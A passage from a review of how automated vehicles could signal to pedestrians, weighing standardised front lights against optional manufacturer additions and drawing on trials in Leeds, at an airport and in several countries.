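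An airport trial by Monzel and colleagues, which de Winter and Dodou describe, shows how a new but uniform signal can work in a controlled setting. For three and a half months, 102 vehicles used the same front brake light. The 197 staff who answered questions about it reported positive experiences moderately often (3.35 on a scale from 1, never, to 5, very often) and negative ones less often (1.99). An airport is an easy place to introduce a signal because the same people see the same vehicles every day. Learning the signal would take longer in a city, where there would always be visitors who were new to it.

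Familiarity may still have a lasting advantage. De Winter and Dodou ask whether people under stress or time pressure would forget what they had learned about a new signal and fall back on what comes naturally. If so, a light band that works well in calm experiments could fail in an emergency. Researchers could test this by teaching people a new signal and then making them respond to it in a hurry.

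The evidence supports uniformity more firmly than it supports any one familiar signal. Flashed headlights worked immediately in Leeds but would be a poor choice for the whole of Europe. The walking figure is a better candidate because people in many countries know it, but it is usually green in Europe and white in the United States, so regulators would still have to choose between the two.

### A common minimum with optional additions

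Tran and colleagues propose a two-layer compromise. Every vehicle would have a basic signal with features fixed worldwide, and manufacturers could add to it for particular places or groups of people. For example, a car might give more explicit reassurance in a city where automated vehicles are new. They suggest regulating colour, brightness, rhythm, position and activation.

| Feature | What the rule would fix | What it would leave open |
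|---|---|---|
| Colour | A narrow range of shades that people don't confuse with green or a marker lamp | The exact shade within the range |
| Brightness | A minimum for daylight and a maximum for night | The type of lamp |
| Rhythm | The number of pulses per second | How each pulse brightens and fades |
| Position | A zone on the front of the vehicle | The lamp's shape, such as a strip or a ring |
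| Activation | When the light may come on and when it must go off | How the car detects people |

Some of these choices depend on each other. If the light comes on when the car starts braking 40 metres away, people must be able to see it at that distance in sunlight. Participants in the Leeds simulator noticed the band only when the car was closer than that. A slow rhythm might allow only two pulses before the car stopped, while a fast one could suggest that the car was about to move off.

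When the light turns on and off is its most important feature and the hardest to regulate. It could come on before the car brakes, when it starts braking or only after it has stopped. An early signal saves the pedestrian more time, but a late one is easier to check against the car's motion. The rule would also have to limit the light to cars that are giving way to somebody they have detected, and set how long before moving again they must turn it off.

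A laboratory can measure a lamp's colour and brightness, but to check when the lamp comes on, regulators would have to test the driving software with pedestrians, parked cars and other traffic, and perhaps do so again after updates. They may be tempted to standardise the lamp first and let manufacturers decide when it comes on. That could be worse than having no standard, because identical lights would have different meanings and pedestrians would have no way to know which one applied. Tran and colleagues give activation as an example of what to standardise for marker lamps, which are much simpler because they depend only on whether the car is driving itself.

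The rule would also have to specify whether the light is compulsory. As with marker lamps, an optional light would leave pedestrians unsure what its absence meant.

Tran and colleagues support their proposal with the example of turn signals. Regulations tightly control the colour, blink frequency and visibility of these signals but let manufacturers choose between simple bulbs, strips and "wiping" animations. This is a good precedent for letting manufacturers style a lamp, but a weaker one for letting them add words, sounds or projections, because a wiping animation still means only that the car is turning.

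### Common hardware with regional software

Wesseling divides the system differently, starting from a survey in China, Germany and the United States that compared seven technologies, including displays, lights, sounds and assistants in wearable devices. Displays, augmented reality and roadside equipment scored highest for trust and usability in all three countries. Chinese participants were keener than the others on wearable assistants and augmented reality, while Germans and Americans preferred displays on the car.

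She considers different hardware for each region impractical because cars cross borders. Vehicles would share the same equipment, and software would adapt the information to local expectations. The car would display nothing when its intention was already clear. In ambiguous situations it would display coloured symbols, and in urgent ones it would add sound.

Common hardware would help manufacturers, who could sell one car in many countries. It would help pedestrians less, because they learn the pictures on a screen, not the type of screen. They would benefit only if every manufacturer in a region used the same software, or at least the same symbols. Even then, a German visiting China would see the Chinese version of the signals.

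The need for regional versions is also uncertain. The survey measured what people preferred. In Wesseling's later headset experiment, participants in China and Germany ranked the designs in almost the same order. Text has to change with the language, but there is less evidence that symbols must. Wesseling recommends traffic symbols as a common basis, so the regional differences might be small.

Some common parts of her proposal are controversial. She recommends framing messages from the pedestrian's point of view because people in all three countries preferred this, but ISO's guidance and most reviews advise against telling pedestrians what to do. Augmented reality and roadside equipment would also need agreement from well beyond the car industry.

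Two manufacturers might classify the same junction differently, so that one car displayed a symbol and another did not. A pedestrian could reasonably think that only the first was giving way. Adding sound in an emergency could also confuse people, who might hear it for the first time when they have least time to work out what it means. Regulators would have to define "ambiguous" and "urgent" as carefully as the symbols.

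### When additions confuse people again

Optional additions could bring back the confusion that a common signal is meant to remove. Wang and colleagues explained the pulsing band to their participants three times, the last time on the day of the experiment. When the whole pod pulsed blue as well, eight of the 25 still thought the signal meant they should get out of the way. Several compared the pod to an emergency vehicle. Participants also felt less safe than with the band alone.

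The designers had meant the glow to reinforce the band's message, and it pulsed at the same speed. They first made it cyan, but changed it to blue after a pilot test suggested people might have trouble seeing the band against the cyan. An addition can therefore hide the common signal or change what people think it means, even if its designer doesn't intend it to.

The lit paving tiles were popular but misleading. Participants often thought the tiles showed the pod's planned path, although they lit up only as the pod rolled over them. A pedestrian who made this mistake might stand on dark tiles directly in front of the pod and think they were safe.

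*Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* found that text and symbols improved on the light alone. The words "slowing" and "stopped" probably helped because they made the light's meaning more specific, whereas a glowing pod reminded people of something else. But 14 of the 32 participants said the symbols could be unclear, especially the standing figure.

Both experiments had only one automated vehicle with a signal at a time, so they can't show what happens when two cars share a light but have different additions. Having more to read seems to have delayed people in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, and a common light wouldn't necessarily make up for that.

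A rule for the common signal would therefore also have to limit the additions. It could require them to leave the light clearly visible and to appear only while the light is on. It could also require manufacturers to test each addition on people who haven't been told what it means, including when the car isn't giving way to them. The glowing pod would probably fail such a test, while the word "stopped" would probably pass among people who can read it. These limits would take away some of the freedom that makes the compromise attractive to manufacturers.
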